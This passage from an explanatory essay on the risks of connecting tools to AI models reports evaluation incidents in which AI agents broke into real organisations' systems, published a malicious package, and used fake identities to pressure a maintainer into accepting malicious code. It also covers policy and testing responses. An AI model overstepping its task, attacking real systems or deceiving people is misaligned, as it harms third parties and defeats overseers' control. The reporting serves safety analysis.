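OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and find a piece of secret information. The instructions falsely described the whole environment as a simulation with no internet access.

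In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company but found a real one with the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing it on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation. In the last incident, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found signs that the company was not part of the exercise.

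Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better to evidence that a target is real. It also cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents, because the models faced different situations.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond their task. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

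These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because some runs influenced others. One agent left public messages and accounts on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the person responsible for approving the code, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that some came close.

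Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. A developer who upgrades an assistant's model but keeps all its tools could make the same mistake.

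Neither set of tests shows how often this would happen in ordinary use. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions include, such as filters that block cyberattacks. Anthropic claims that its usual safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in its incidents, but gives no test results to support this. Both organisations have asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for independent reviews.

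### Do tools add danger if the services already exist?

A sceptic could argue that tool servers add little danger because they mostly connect models to services people can already use. Anyone could download the programs the spies used. In Anthropic's tests, Claude got in with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't find any complex flaws. In AISI's tests, an alert human reviewer was enough to stop the most serious attempt.

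But a model can use these services faster, against more targets and in combination. At its peak, the spying campaign made several requests per second, and Claude worked on multiple targets at once. Programs for scanning networks, testing passwords and searching databases had long existed, but a person had to read the output of one and decide what to do with the next. With these programs connected to it, Claude could do most of that work itself. Ordinary tools can also become dangerous in combination, as in the Supabase case.

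Stein also warns that many agents built on the same model could make the same mistake at once. If thousands of them reacted to a rumour by withdrawing their users' money, they could cause a bank run. Stein notes that such risks are still mostly theoretical.

The evidence for the reply is incomplete. Anthropic didn't compare the campaign with a human team using the same programs, so nobody knows how much time Claude saved after subtracting the time people spent checking its invented results. Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups could now attempt similar attacks. This is plausible, but the campaign doesn't show it, because the attackers were well funded and professional.

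Connecting a single tool for everyday use probably adds little risk in most cases, because the user could have done the same task by hand, such as moving a meeting in a calendar. This argument is much weaker for an agent that combines many tools for hours, because the amount of harm no longer depends on how much work people can do themselves.

### Who tests the combination?

System cards include tests of how well a model answers questions with web search, how often hidden instructions mislead it in a browser, and how it performs on cybersecurity tasks with tools. But the developer picks the tools, and not every developer describes them as fully as Anthropic did when reporting its results on Humanity's Last Exam.

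A developer may also have to revise its conclusions after release. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Developers' safety frameworks set out when a company must assess a model and what it must do if the model is too dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers major changes to how the company offers an existing model, if those changes make the earlier assessment out of date. A powerful new browsing tool from OpenAI could therefore lead to a new assessment. The rule is harder to apply to a tool server that a user connects, because OpenAI hasn't changed anything.

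The EU's AI Act lists the tools a model can access among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The provider of a model that does must evaluate it and reduce the risks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a tool server involves no training, so a company that adds a payment tool to its assistant wouldn't take on a provider's duties by doing so.

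All three approaches put most of the responsibility on the model's developer, who can't test every combination. PromptArmor counted 487 connectors in Claude's directory. The number of possible pairs is

487 × 486 ÷ 2 = 118,341

and there are more than 19 million possible groups of three. These totals leave out private servers and any changes that connectors make after a test.

Testing kinds of access would be more realistic than testing individual products. For example, a developer could test a model with one tool that reads private data, one that returns text from strangers and one that sends messages. The results would apply roughly to many connectors, though they would miss problems caused by a particular tool's description or code.

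The host can best apply such results, because it has the user's full list of tools and the model's developer may not. When a user connects a new tool, or an existing server adds one, the host could check whether the assistant now has a risky combination of tools and offer a more restrictive setting. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to verify their identity before an agent makes a large payment or files a legal registration.

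AISI is making similar changes to its own tests. Its cybersecurity tests will no longer give agents internet access by default, so testers will have to justify it each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions outside the task during a test. Most people who connect a new tool to their assistant have no comparable monitoring.
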